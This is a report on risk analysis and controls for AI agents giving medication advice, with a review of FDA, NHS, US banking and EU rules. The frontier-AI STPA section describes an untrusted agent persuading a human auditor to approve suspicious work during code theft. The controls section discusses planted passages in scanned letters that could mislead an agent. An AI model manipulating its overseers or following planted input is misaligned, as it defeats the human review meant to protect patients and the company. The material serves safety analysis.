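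### Decision support at the Department of Veterans Affairs

Thomas and colleagues used STPA to study clinical decision support at the US Department of Veterans Affairs. Their study covers the people and procedures around software that advises clinicians, many of which an AI agent would also need. It is not direct evidence about AI agents, because the department's software uses fixed rules to produce alerts and reminders.

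The main text lists 13 unsafe control actions, and only one belongs to the alert software. Seven belong to the team that maintains the rules, four to clinicians and one to the council of clinicians that requests new rules. The software's unsafe action is failing to produce an alert when the server is overloaded. In the scenario for it, the software receives no information that capacity is short, so it skips checks without warning anyone.

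Other scenarios have close parallels in an agent's work. In one, a clinician types a drug's name into a free-text note, expecting the system to find it, but the rules read only formal entries, so no interaction alert appears. The model in the NHS study had the same limitation because it received coded entries but no notes. A doctor using such an agent could wrongly assume that it had read the whole record.

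In another scenario, a guideline changes but the council doesn't know which rules depend on it, so the old advice stays in use. An FMEA could list "outdated rule" as a failure mode. In the STPA, the cause is that nobody in the department is responsible for connecting each rule to its source and watching for changes. A clinic that gives an agent a library of guidelines could leave the same gap.

Information about failures was also scarce. Three or four people managed thousands of rules, and they usually learned that a rule was broken only when a clinician reported it. Detailed logs were kept for only 30 days. An FMEA team there would have little basis for its occurrence scores, since a rule that silently stopped working would lead to few reports and its detailed logs would soon be gone.

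These findings rest partly on interviews with the department's experts, and the report presents its lists as incomplete. It doesn't estimate how often each scenario happens or how many patients it affects. Some of the weaknesses, such as the deleted logs, existed in the department at the time, while others were possibilities the analysts inferred from the diagram.

### STPA for frontier AI

In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) applied the method to an AI company that uses an agent of unknown trustworthiness for its own research. The loss to prevent was theft of the company's code. Mylius started from an existing sketch of an argument that such an agent could be used safely, then drew the control structure and explored four unsafe actions in detail.

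Several of the resulting scenarios depend as much on people as on software. In one, the agent persuades a human auditor to approve work the auditor would otherwise find suspicious. In another, staff notice an attempted theft but delay shutting the agent down because they are under pressure to finish a project. A clinic could face milder versions of both, such as a doctor persuaded by well-written reasons, or a manager who keeps a faulty agent running because the waiting list is long.

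Mylius presents such cases as an advantage of STPA, because an analyst doesn't have to assume that a component failed. But the comparison is weak evidence that STPA is better than other structured methods. The earlier sketch wasn't meant to be complete, so a careful second look using any method would probably have added to it. Mylius doesn't claim that only STPA could have found these causes, and did not run an FMEA on the same system.

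Critics object that STPA takes too much time and depends on the analyst's judgment. Mylius answers the objection about time by citing a pilot at Google in which two engineers worked part-time for five months and found defects whose repair, by Google's own estimate, would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. Mylius also replies that expert judgment may be the best available basis when data are sparse and the possible harm is severe. This second reply is less persuasive for a clinic that runs hundreds of reviews a week, because the clinic can collect data.

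### What each method can miss

| | FMEA | STPA |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Steps in a process and the ways they fail | Losses and the instructions that could cause them |
| Result | A ranked list of failures | Unsafe actions with scenarios, usually unranked |
| Easy to miss | Harm that occurs when every part works as designed, and combinations of failures | How often a failure occurs, and errors peculiar to one model |

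The ibuprofen that the patient bought in a shop illustrates the first gap. The record lists every prescription, the agent reads it correctly, and the doctor signs advice that is sound for the drugs listed. A team looking for a faulty step might find none. It would be more likely to notice that nobody asks the patient what medicines she buys herself if it drew the flow of information.

The difference is one of emphasis, though, because a good FMEA team can also find gaps in responsibility. In the radiotherapy study, the third-ranked failure was that no one was assigned to check the software's outlines of organs and tumors. An FMEA team can also look for combinations of failures by adding a fault tree, a diagram that starts from a bad outcome and traces the events that could produce it. *Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications* (Mercolli, Rominger and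 Shi, 2022) recommends using FMEA and fault trees together for clinical machine learning. A fault tree for the gabapentin overdose would show that the agent had to give false advice and the doctor had to sign it.

STPA has the opposite weakness, because it can show that a kind of error would be dangerous but not that a particular model makes it. The model in the NHS study was repeatedly wrong about what the heart drug Monomil XL contains. An STPA could establish that false drug facts are dangerous, but a diagram of the clinic would not reveal this model's error about this brand. To find such errors, someone has to run the model on real or realistic cases and label what goes wrong, and a taxonomy built from those cases supplies that detail. The diagram can also be incomplete, and if the team leaves out the shop, the analysis may miss the ibuprofen.

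The time available limits both methods. *Testing Failure Mode and Effect Analysis* describes a six-month trial in a hospital for children and adolescents, where staff proposed 19 topics for analysis and completed eight. Lack of time stopped seven of the other 11.

A small clinic could use STPA to look for missing information and unclear responsibilities, then use labeled test cases to measure how often the agent gives each kind of unsafe advice. In the ibuprofen example, STPA would show that nobody asks patients which painkillers they buy. The clinic could then call 100 patients who take apixaban and ask them, which would give a first estimate of how many are at risk.

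## Controls for each class of failure

Once a clinic knows which failures are likely to harm patients, it has to choose risk controls, most of which work against only some classes of failure. For example, a better drug reference can correct a false claim about gabapentin, but it can't show that the patient buys ibuprofen.

| Class of failure | Control | Why it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated facts | Look up each drug fact in an authoritative reference | The model no longer has to supply the fact from its training |
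| Misapplied rules | Write thresholds and fixed exceptions into ordinary software | Comparing a dose with a limit takes no judgment, and software does it the same way every time |
| Omissions | Required questions and a checklist | An empty box is visible, while a missing sentence is not |
| Miscalibrated confidence | Abstain below a tested threshold | Doubtful cases go to a person instead of becoming advice |
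| Errors that spread through steps | Check results between steps | Stopping a misread blood test protects every dose that depends on it |
| Attacks | Separate trusted from untrusted input | A scanned letter can inform the review without changing the agent's instructions |
| Failures between agent and person | Review designed to expose errors | The doctor sees the blood test and the drug entry next to the advice |

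### Looking up facts

Retrieval is the most widely studied way to reduce hallucinations in healthcare, according to the review *Mitigating hallucinations in healthcare AI*. In retrieval, software finds relevant documents and adds them to the model's input.

Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review*, tested a simple form of this control at a Shanghai hospital. A small open model, Qwen3-14B, reviewed 213 prescriptions with and without the drugs' official package inserts. The software found each insert by the drug's code and copied the sections on uses, doses, interactions and other risks into the prompt. If it had no insert for a drug, it flagged the drug for the pharmacist to check by hand, so a failed lookup could not go unnoticed.

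The inserts cut the number of prescriptions with a hallucination from 42 (19.7%) to 10 (4.7%). Liu and colleagues count any statement that contradicts the insert or accepted guidance as a hallucination, so some of these errors would be misapplied rules under this report's definitions. Eight of the ten remaining errors concerned drug interactions, mostly in prescriptions with more than two drugs, where the model had to combine information from several inserts.

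The tool could have corrected the claim that the liver breaks down gabapentin. But it had no access to the patient's kidney function or allergies, so it could not have noticed that her usual dose had become too high.

Other results are mixed. *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models* reports that retrieval cut hallucinations from 42% to 4% on questions about a German surgical guideline, but accuracy improved mainly in weaker models. *Toward trustworthy diagnostic AI* cites a study in which retrieval lowered the accuracy of two of three models on questions about preventive antibiotics.

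Long conversations can also weaken the effect. In *RAG in clinical practice*, Jung, Cho and colleagues (2026) gave a clinical retrieval system the same query 100 times. It hallucinated in 5% of runs with no earlier conversation and in 40% after ten earlier exchanges. A clinic should therefore also test lookups late in a long review.

### A guideline applied to a dying patient

In the NHS medication study, the model called the heart drug Monomil XL an opioid, an error that retrieval can repair. Retrieval can't repair the model's recommendation to restart four drugs that a frail woman had stopped as part of end-of-life planning.

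| | False drug fact | Guideline wrongly applied |
|---|---|---|
| What retrieval returns | The true ingredient, isosorbide mononitrate | Guidelines that recommend the four drugs |
| Effect on the advice | The reason for it disappears | It looks better supported |
| Control that fits | The lookup itself | A required question about the goal of her care |

Retrieval could even make the second failure more dangerous. In an earlier study, physicians resisted far fewer wrong recommendations when a source seemed to support them.

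The model's prompt already told it to consider whether a patient was receiving palliative care, and not to infer a need for treatment from frailty codes alone. But the model had little to apply those instructions to, because the coded records contained nothing about the patient's wishes or prognosis. A fuller library with guidance on end-of-life care might help, but it would not supply that information. Normand and colleagues conclude that better retrieval "will not address the dominant failure modes".

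A required question helps only if someone answers it. For a patient on the palliative care register, the clinic's software could withhold any proposal to restart a preventive drug until the doctor records the goal of treatment.

### Coded rules and checks between steps

Rule checks can compare an agent's advice with the conditions under which it may give that advice. Wu, Nagori and Kamaleswaran (2026), in *Deployment protocol and base model jointly determine residual risk*, tested such a checker on five models. Each model had to fill in a form with its answer, stating the kind of advice, its confidence, any missing information and the patient whose record it had used. Fixed rules then checked the form and the answer:

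- A model that lists required information as missing cannot recommend treatment.
- A model with low confidence has to refer the case if the advice goes beyond general information.
- If a tool call uses another patient's identifier, the software blocks the answer and allows no second attempt.

For most other violations, the checker returned the answer to the model for correction up to twice, then sent the case to a clinician. The table shows results for four of the models on 200 invented cases.

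| Model | Violations without checks | Violations reaching the user with checks | Answers delivered with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11.0% | 0.0% | 99.5% |
| Gemma 4 | 6.5% | 1.0% | 99.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.5% | 1.0% | 65.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 65.0% | 3.0% | 21.5% |

Claude's answers became compliant mainly because it corrected them. Qwen's violations seldom reached the user mainly because the checker withheld most of its answers.

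These rates measure compliance with the checker's own rules, a much weaker standard than good advice. An emergency physician reviewed 30 delivered answers from a larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, which had a violation rate of 0.0% with the checks on. The physician judged five of the 30 potentially harmful, two of them catastrophic. The errors included misread laboratory results and a missed neurological emergency. With one reviewer and 30 answers, the true share of potentially harmful answers could be from 7% to 34%.

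The rules about confidence and missing information also depend on what the model enters on its form. A model that doesn't detect missing information will leave that field blank, and an overconfident model will report confidence above the threshold when it should have abstained. A clinic therefore has to set its abstention threshold from the model's measured accuracy.

Separating trusted from untrusted input also relies on fixed rules. The software could label each text by origin, take instructions only from the clinic and take drug facts only from the drug reference. This would keep the agent from accepting a scanned letter's false claims about how the body processes gabapentin, but a forged diagnosis could still get through because letters are a normal source of diagnoses. Checking outside material separately may help, since the models Sakib and colleagues tested rejected most planted passages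 when asked to check only those passages.

### Reminders, second models and reviewers

A safety reminder takes almost no effort to add. In a study led by Mount Sinai and published in *Communications Medicine* in September 2026, researchers gave 20 open-weight models clinical instructions that conflicted with safety. Brief reminders to verify such requests or refer them to someone else cut potentially harmful choices from 16.6% to 10.1%, and 19 of the 20 models improved (Nordqvist, 2026, *Safety reminders reduce unsafe choices in a clinical AI study*).

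The reminders prevented about four in ten of the harmful choices. The test had 601 cases, 501 of them variants of 50 templates, and the models chose from prepared options, so the rates don't estimate risk in a hospital. Repeating these cases under different conditions produced the more than 10 million outputs. In about a fifth of the groups of ten identical runs, the answers fell into more than one category, so one safe answer is weak evidence that the next will be safe.

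Reminders can also make performance worse. In NOHARM, Wu and colleagues added a prompt that asked for complete recommendations. It improved general-purpose models but made four clinical retrieval tools worse, possibly because the developers had already tuned the tools' instructions. Without that prompt, those tools had the lowest rates of severe error in the study, though retrieval may not be the only reason, since they are finished products.

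Having a second model review the advice is a more expensive control. In NOHARM, the overall score was 2.6 percentage points higher when a model reviewed another model's advice than when it reviewed its own. The strength of the final reviewer mattered more than using a different model, and a poorly chosen team could do worse than its best member alone.

Human review works better when the reviewer can see the evidence. In the Shanghai study, two junior pharmacists reviewed prescriptions with and without a tool that linked each alert to the package insert.

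| | Errors found | Sound prescriptions passed | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmacist alone | 55% | 94.0% | 82.6% |
| Tool alone | 100% | 90.1% | 93.0% |
| Pharmacist with tool | 98% | 96.7% | 97.2% |

The pharmacists correctly dismissed 10 of the tool's 15 false alarms and wrongly dismissed one real problem. More experienced pharmacists would probably gain less. A clinician's approval alone is a much weaker control. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* reports that clinicians in African primary care fully or partly adopted 67 of 115 pieces of potentially harmful advice.

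### Two checks with the same blind spot

To see how residual risk depends on the way controls combine, suppose the medication-review agent gives dangerous advice in 100 of 10,000 reviews. A rule check catches 90% of these errors and a second model catches 80%. If the two checks miss errors independently, the number that pass both is:

100 × 0.10 × 0.20 = 2

Now suppose that neither check can detect eight of the 100 errors, because both checks rely on a record that doesn't mention ibuprofen. The rule check still misses ten errors in total, these eight and two others. The second model still misses 20, these eight and 12 others. If the checks are independent on the remaining 92 errors, the number that pass both is:

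8 + 92 × (2/92) × (12/92) ≈ 8.3

To estimate the harm from these errors, we again assume that doctors sign 40% of the faulty advice and that 5% of the affected patients suffer serious harm.

| | No checks | Independent checks | Shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous errors left per 10,000 reviews | 100 | 2 | 8.3 |
| Serious harm | 1 in 5,000 reviews | 1 in 250,000 | About 1 in 60,000 |

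If the clinic's limit is one serious harm in 100,000 reviews, the independent checks meet it, but the checks with a shared blind spot do not. Testing each check separately would show catch rates of 90% and 80% in both cases. To detect the difference, the clinic has to run both checks on the same faulty reviews and count the errors that pass both.

Because the two checks share a blind spot, raising the share of errors the second model catches from 80% to 90% would only lower the number of remaining errors from 8.3 to 8.0. If the checks were independent, it would halve the residual risk. Asking patients what they buy would reduce errors more than improving the model. The estimate of remaining errors may still be too low, because a doctor who relies on the same record would probably sign more than 40% of the errors that both checks missed.

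AI models share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when different companies had built them.

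A clinic that sends a case for review only when two models disagree would miss these shared errors. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out that an internally consistent shared error leaves no contradiction to detect. Using a different kind of model may not help much. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports that language models acting as judges repeated nearly all of a decision model's confident errors.

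### Alert fatigue and excessive referral

Alert fatigue sets in when people see so many false alarms that they stop taking alerts seriously. The share of alerts that are false depends on both the tool and how common errors are. In the Shanghai sample, experts found a problem with 29.1% of prescriptions. The table applies the tool's measured performance to places where errors are rarer.

| Prescriptions with an error | Real problems flagged per 1,000 | False alarms per 1,000 | Share of alerts that are real |
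|---|---|---|---|
| 29.1% | 291 | 70 | 81% |
| 10% | 100 | 89 | 53% |
| 5% | 50 | 94 | 35% |

Better advice therefore makes the alerts less reliable. If the clinic improves its agent so that its error rate falls from 10% to 5%, the share of an unchanged checker's alerts that are wrong will rise from about half to about two-thirds. The clinic would need to adjust the checker or stop showing its least useful alerts.

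When there are few alerts, people may instead assume that anything without an alert is safe. With the tool, the pharmacists' average review time fell from 2.33 to 1.12 minutes per prescription, partly because it had already marked the suspicious ones. Liu and colleagues warn that busy pharmacists could neglect prescriptions with no alert, and they recommend auditing these regularly.

When an agent refers too many cases, the work moves to clinicians. At the rates in the rule-checking study, 1,000 cases would produce about five withheld answers with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and about 785 with Qwen 2.5 7B. If a clinic reported only the violations that reached users, the two models would look similarly safe.

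Withholding advice also carries medical risk. The physician in that study reviewed 20 messages that had replaced blocked or referred answers. The physician found none potentially harmful, but all 20 lacked critical information because they only told the reader to consult a provider. The control had replaced possible errors of commission with errors of omission. The patient may be no safer unless a clinician responds quickly, since doing nothing carried a potential for severe harm in 37% of the NOHARM cases.

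### Detecting failures as they happen

A clinic also needs controls that work after release, because patients, guidelines and models change. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* describes automated monitoring that tracks an agent's behavior in real time, flags anomalies, and stops the agent or alerts a person. This monitoring is needed more when the stakes are higher, actions are harder to undo, and the agent has more freedom to choose tools and store memories.

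That work focuses on agents that act on their own, while a recommending agent leaves time to intervene before the doctor signs. During a medication review, a monitor could pause the agent if it:

- opens another patient's record,
- proposes a dose without consulting the drug reference, or
- exceeds the dose limit for the patient's kidney function.

Either of the last two rules would have stopped the faulty gabapentin review. None of the rules would have revealed the ibuprofen, because a monitor can detect only what someone has set it up to detect or what departs from the agent's usual behavior.

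Partnership on AI warns that monitoring can cost as much as running the agent, and that a badly adjusted monitor can overwhelm users or miss critical failures. But an automated check can be inexpensive. In the randomized trial at Penda Health, Agweyu and colleagues found that the AI check cost an average of $0.04 per patient, and the median visit lasted 11 minutes with or without it.

### Incident reports and revised estimates

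Some failures become known only when a clinician or patient reports them. In August 2026, ECRI, a patient safety nonprofit, expanded its Problem Reporting Network to cover errors, malfunctions and near misses involving AI. The network has taken confidential reports about medical technology since 1972. ECRI's clinicians and engineers investigate each report and tell the sender what they found. If they identify a safety risk, ECRI issues a hazard report to manufacturers, healthcare providers and regulators.

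ECRI surveyed 124 people, mostly managers responsible for quality, safety or compliance. In the past year, 31% had encountered an AI output they believed was wrong or misleading, 34% had not, and 35% were unsure. Nine percent reported that an AI error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care. These are shares of respondents, so they don't indicate how often AI tools fail. The large "unsure" group suggests that many errors would go unreported.

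An incident report is more useful if it records the failure mode separately from the cause and the harm. Suppose an AI agent makes the same false claim about gabapentin twice. One doctor deletes it, and another signs off on it, after which the patient falls. A clinic that records only injuries would count one event. Coding both as hallucinated facts shows that the failure was repeated, and recording the model's version helps establish whether an update introduced it.

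Reports can reveal new kinds of failure but not how often they occur, so the clinic should also audit a random sample that includes reviews with no alert and no complaint.

Suppose that before release the agent wrongly advised stopping a specialist's drug in one of 200 test reviews, or 0.5%. After release, the clinic audits 400 random reviews and finds seven such errors. If the model and the mix of patients are the same, the clinic can combine the results:

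(1 + 7) / (200 + 400) = 1.3%

Under the same assumptions about signing and harm, the estimated risk rises from 1 in 10,000 reviews to 1 in 3,750. The clinic can also use the audit to check the assumption that doctors sign 40% of such advice by counting how many of the seven recommendations they signed, although seven cases would give only a rough answer. If the developer has changed the model since the tests, the clinic should leave out the old 200 reviews and start a new estimate from the audit.

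## What regulators and standards require

A clinic can choose to keep a risk file, which records its agent's hazards, controls and audit results, but the law sometimes requires one. Whether it does depends on the country, the kind of decision and sometimes the form of the advice. The last column of the table covers generative AI, which means models, such as language models, that produce text, images or other content.

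| Setting | Who has to keep a formal risk file | Position on generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| US medicine | The maker, if the software counts as a medical device | No specific guidance yet |
| England's NHS | The maker and the organization that uses the software | No exclusion |
| US banking | Nobody, under the main guidance on models | Outside that guidance |
| European Union | Makers of medical devices now, and makers of other high-risk systems from December 2027 | Included |

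### An ISO guide that leaves out language models

ISO 14971 applies to every medical device, including one that runs on a language model, but it contains no specific advice on machine learning. In 2023 AAMI, a US association that writes standards for medical technology, published a guide called TIR34971 that fills some of that gap. It covers data quality, bias, data storage and security, overtrust by users, and systems that keep learning after release.

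In June 2026 ISO (2026) published a guide on the same subject, ISO/TS 24971-2. Its scope excludes devices "employing large language models (LLM) or generative AI". The final draft, which the Slovenian standards body SIST (2026) circulated, credits AAMI's guide as a source and adds no requirements to ISO 14971. The maker of a device with a language model must therefore still carry out the whole ISO 14971 process, but without this guidance.

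NSF's *Medical device manufacturers working with machine learning finally have an ISO-level companion* (2026) describes a 15-row table of hazards as the most useful part of the new guide. The hazards include data quality, overfitting (when a model fits its training data too closely to work on new cases), bias, data storage and overtrust. Many of these are failure causes under the definitions used here. Overtrust fits most clearly into one of the seven classes of failure, failures between agent and person.

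NSF also calls the exclusion "conceptually leaky", because language models fit the guide's own definition of machine learning. Suppose a hospital uses a language model only to sort referral letters into "urgent" and "routine". The guide's methods suit this task, since there are two possible outputs and a doctor can say which is right, but its scope statement excludes the model. NSF expects makers of such hybrid devices to decide where the guide applies and justify the decision in their risk files. The medication-review agent is more clearly outside the guide's scope, because it writes free text and there is often no single right answer to compare it with.

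### Four criteria for advice to doctors

In the United States, software that supports medical decisions is a medical device unless it meets four criteria in a 2016 law, the 21st Century Cures Act. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets them. The guidance isn't binding, but a developer who ignores it risks selling an unauthorized device. Here is how the criteria might apply to the medication-review agent.

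| Criterion | What the software has to do | The medication-review agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Avoid analyzing medical images, or signals and patterns from tests and monitors | Probably meets it, because it reads individual blood test results |
| 2 | Work from medical information, such as records, guidelines and drug labels | Meets it |
| 3 | Support a health professional's decision without giving a specific directive | Uncertain, because it often proposes a single change |
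| 4 | Let the professional independently review the basis for the advice | Depends on what the doctor can see |

The line between a test result and a pattern is blurry. For example, software that interprets a hospital patient's daily blood panel and suggests intravenous fluids can fall outside device regulation, but software that estimates the size of a heart attack from repeated troponin readings over 24 hours is a device.

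The FDA relaxed its approach to Criterion 3 in January 2026. Under the 2022 guidance, software that gave one specific answer instead of a list of options counted as a device. Such software still fails the criterion, but the FDA doesn't intend to enforce device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) point out in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that the agency could withdraw this leniency.

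In the gabapentin case, a lower dose may well be the only appropriate option. But an agent that misapplies a rule can also present its answer as the only option. The model in the NHS medication study did this when it advised withholding a specialist's drug instead of consulting the specialist. A developer would therefore need evidence that the agent recognizes when a patient has several reasonable options.

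A small change in purpose can also end the leniency. The FDA would tolerate software that predicts a patient's future risk of cardiovascular events from blood pressure, smoking and similar facts. The same software would be a regulated device if it predicted an event in the next 24 hours. Gonzalez and Newberger note that the guidance leaves unclear which time frames between these two are permissible.

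Criterion 4 is probably the hardest for an agent built on a commercial language model to meet. The FDA recommends that developers identify the software's inputs, flag missing data and describe in plain language how they developed and tested it. Doctors should be able to judge whether the underlying data represent their own patients. In one FDA example, software suggests follow-up after a mammogram, and its makers disclose that they trained it on 100,000 cases from ten sites. The software still counts as a device, partly because its makers don't explain how separate the training and test data were or which facts about the patient led to the advice.

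The clinic's developer could show the doctor the blood test and the drug entry behind each proposal, but it could hardly describe the data behind another company's language model in the same detail. The FDA accepts other ways to make the basis of advice reviewable, so showing the evidence might be enough, but the guidance leaves this unclear.

None of the four criteria depends directly on how often the advice is wrong or how much harm an error could do. A ranked list of chemotherapy drugs can qualify for the exemption, although a bad choice could kill the patient. The exemption relies largely on the doctor's ability to catch mistakes, which is often weaker than it appears. The exemption covers only advice for health professionals, so software that gives the same advice to patients still counts as a device.

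### Whether the FDA dropped automation bias

Law firms disagree about what the 2026 revision removed. According to *"Deregulation" on the Menu*, on JD Supra, the FDA widened the exemption by removing two factors, automation bias and the urgency of the decision. AGG's *(Don't Fear) the Regulator* treats both as still in force.

The guidance supports AGG. The FDA moved its discussion of time-critical decisions from Criterion 3 to Criterion 4, where it warns that automation bias grows when people have too little time to consider other information. The FDA considers the level of automation and the urgency of the decision when judging whether a doctor can really review the advice. A correction on January 29 deleted a remaining reference to time-critical decisions, which may have added to the confusion.

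Gonzalez and Newberger think the move changes little, since software has to meet all four criteria anyway. One useful effect, though, is that an agent that gives a single urgent recommendation, such as a sepsis alert, remains a device, because the leniency for single recommendations covers only software that meets the other criteria.

The FDA uses "errors of commission" and "errors of omission" for the doctor's mistakes, but this report uses them for errors in the agent's advice. If the agent doesn't warn about ibuprofen and the doctor therefore does nothing, a reviewer could record an omission by each.

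### The FDA's discussion paper on generative AI

The FDA has since begun to consider generative AI separately. On August 18, 2026, it released a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, and took comments until October 19. The paper is neither draft nor final guidance. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the agency treats these devices as different because they accept open-ended inputs, their outputs vary, and their behavior can change when a developer alters a prompt or a retrieval method.

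Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, describes a proposed grid for rating risk. One axis is the consequence of relying on a wrong output. The other is what the software does, in four levels:

1. It gives information without directing action.
2. It directs an action.
3. It acts under a health professional's supervision.
4. It acts with full autonomy.

The medication-review agent would probably be at the second level. Lenz compares the grid to ISO 14971's probability and severity of harm, because errors are more likely to cause harm when there is less oversight. The comparison is loose, since an agent that is wrong in one review in ten would get the same rating as one that is wrong in one in 1,000 if both gave the same kind of advice. A maker would still have to measure how often each failure occurs.

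The FDA is also considering a form of evaluation modeled on how doctors qualify. A device would first take standardized tests of knowledge and safety. The maker would then confirm the results in clinical conditions, for example by running the device silently alongside normal care, as Penda Health did with its control group. The agency may accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterward. Lenz doubts this will happen easily, because the FDA has formally allowed such trade-offs before but has been reluctant to make them.

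Lenz's most important criticism is that the paper doesn't explain how a maker should specify correct behavior for a device whose outputs vary. Without that specification, nobody can say what test score is good enough. For the medication-review agent, a maker would have to decide whether advice to "consider a lower dose" passes when the reference answer gives a specific dose.

The FDA received more than 500 comments with conflicting advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the two-axis approach but warns that a poorly calibrated framework could delay patients' access to useful tools. In September 2026, MedTech Dive reported that the FDA was working on guidance and that no device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way. If so, the language-model tools that US doctors already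 use lack FDA authorization for their generative functions.

### Two safety files in the NHS

England's NHS has two clinical safety standards for health software. DCB0129 applies to the maker and DCB0160 to the organization that deploys it. Both apply whether or not the software is a medical device, so a developer needs a risk file even if it argues that its software isn't a device because a doctor reviews every recommendation. The standards predate current language models but don't exclude them.

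Each side must appoint a clinical safety officer, a registered clinician trained in risk management. Each side must also keep a hazard log, which lists each hazard with its causes, possible effects and controls, and write a safety case, an argument from this evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable.

Requiring two files makes sense because the maker and the clinic know different things. The maker of the medication-review agent can test how often it misreads a kidney result, but only the clinic knows whether its staff ask patients about over-the-counter painkillers. An agent that is safe in one clinic could be dangerous in another where doctors have 30 seconds for each review.

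Neither standard lists AI failures, so the quality of the log depends on the people who write it. A team could complete every required document without considering that the agent might omit a referral.

### Bank models and bank agents

For 15 years, US banks managed the risk of their models under guidance called SR 11-7. On April 17, 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other agencies replaced it with SR 26-2. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued the same guidance as Bulletin 2026-13. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving".

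Suppose a bank uses a statistical model to estimate the chance that an applicant will repay a loan. An agent then reads the model's score, the applicant's bank statements and the lending policy, and recommends refusal. The guidance covers the model, including how the bank should test and monitor it, but not the agent's reading of the score. If the agent misapplied a lending rule, it could do the applicant the same harm as a bad score.

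The guidance is not binding, even for the models it covers. Banks won't face supervisory criticism for failing to follow it, and the agencies expect it to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Roval AI's *SR 26-2 lands* quotes a footnote under which a bank's own governance practices should determine the controls for tools the guidance doesn't cover. Other legal duties still apply. US credit law, for instance, requires a lender to give a rejected applicant the specific reasons, so an agent that reaches the right decision for a wrong reason can still cause a legal problem.

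The agencies promised to issue a request for information on banks' use of AI "in the near future". In June they were still only planning it, according to The Financial Express' *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*. The OCC's *2026 Bulletins* (2026) lists no such request from late August to September 11, but it does list proposed guidance on third-party risk, which matters to banks that buy agents from vendors. It is unclear whether the agencies issued the request later in the fall.

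Examiners have received more help than banks. The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), issued on November 4, is a framework for examining how banks use AI, including in credit decisions. ("Super intelligence" is the US government's new term for what it used to call artificial intelligence.) It applies mainly to the generative and agentic systems that the April guidance left out. The OCC suggests rating each use by its potential consequences, how much agency the bank gives the system and how closely people oversee it, more than by technical sophistication. For example, a simple program that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents.

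The OCC's framework for bank examiners sets no expectations for banks, and Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) notes that banks don't have to assess themselves against it. Careful banks will presumably still read it to learn what examiners may look for. State regulators, who supervise about 79% of US banks, published their own examination questions and risk tiers in September, according to Pape's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026).

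A loan officer's approval could lower an agent's rating under the OCC's approach, because human oversight is one of the three factors. The bank should first check how well the officer spots faulty recommendations, for example by planting some and counting how many the officer catches.

### High-risk systems in the European Union

Article 9 of the EU's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to run a risk-management process for as long as the system is in use. The provider must identify foreseeable risks, including those from foreseeable misuse, adopt controls, test the system and judge whether the residual risk is acceptable.

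The EU AI Act covers risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, so the risk management file should include a family's wrongful loss of benefits. This harm would not belong in a file kept under ISO 14971.

High-risk uses include assessing a person's creditworthiness, deciding who is eligible for public benefits, and helping judges research and interpret the law. This list covers legal research agents used by judges but not those used by law firms. Many medical devices also count as high-risk, because EU law generally requires an outside body to review software that informs treatment decisions.

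A system can still be high-risk under the Act even if a human approves its recommendations. The Act exempts some systems that only do preparatory work or don't materially influence a decision, but never one that profiles people. An agent that evaluates an applicant's finances would almost certainly be profiling, even if a loan officer makes every decision.

The Act also names several kinds of failure. Providers must help the people who oversee a system stay aware of automation bias, and must address attacks such as data poisoning, in which someone corrupts a model's training data. The Act separately requires accuracy but doesn't divide inaccurate advice into hallucinations, misapplied rules and omissions, so a provider could report one accuracy figure without disclosing a high rate of dangerous omissions.

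These duties don't apply yet. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them from August 2026 to December 2, 2027, for uses such as credit and benefits, and from August 2027 to August 2, 2028, for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices. Late technical standards were a major reason for the delay. The Johner Institute's *Regulatory requirements for medical devices with machine learning* lists EN 18286, on quality management, as the first harmonized standard under the Act, with others still in preparation. Medical-device makers already have to manage risk under existing EU law, so the delay matters more for credit and benefits.

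### Caution or a gap

Regulators have a reasonable argument for waiting. Stanley (2026), in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, attributes the banking exclusion to the speed of change, which makes definitive guidance impractical. Problems with measurement support this view. In *χ-Bench*, the hallucination rate depended heavily on which errors counted as hallucinations, so the same agents could have passed a regulator's limit under one definition and failed it under another.

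Critics say the exclusions leave people without help where they most need it. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* argues that bankers now have to sort out many concerns about agentic AI for themselves. Excluding agents could also encourage banks to use them in place of statistical models, because the guidance would then no longer cover the decision. Stanley agrees that banks remain responsible for the risk.

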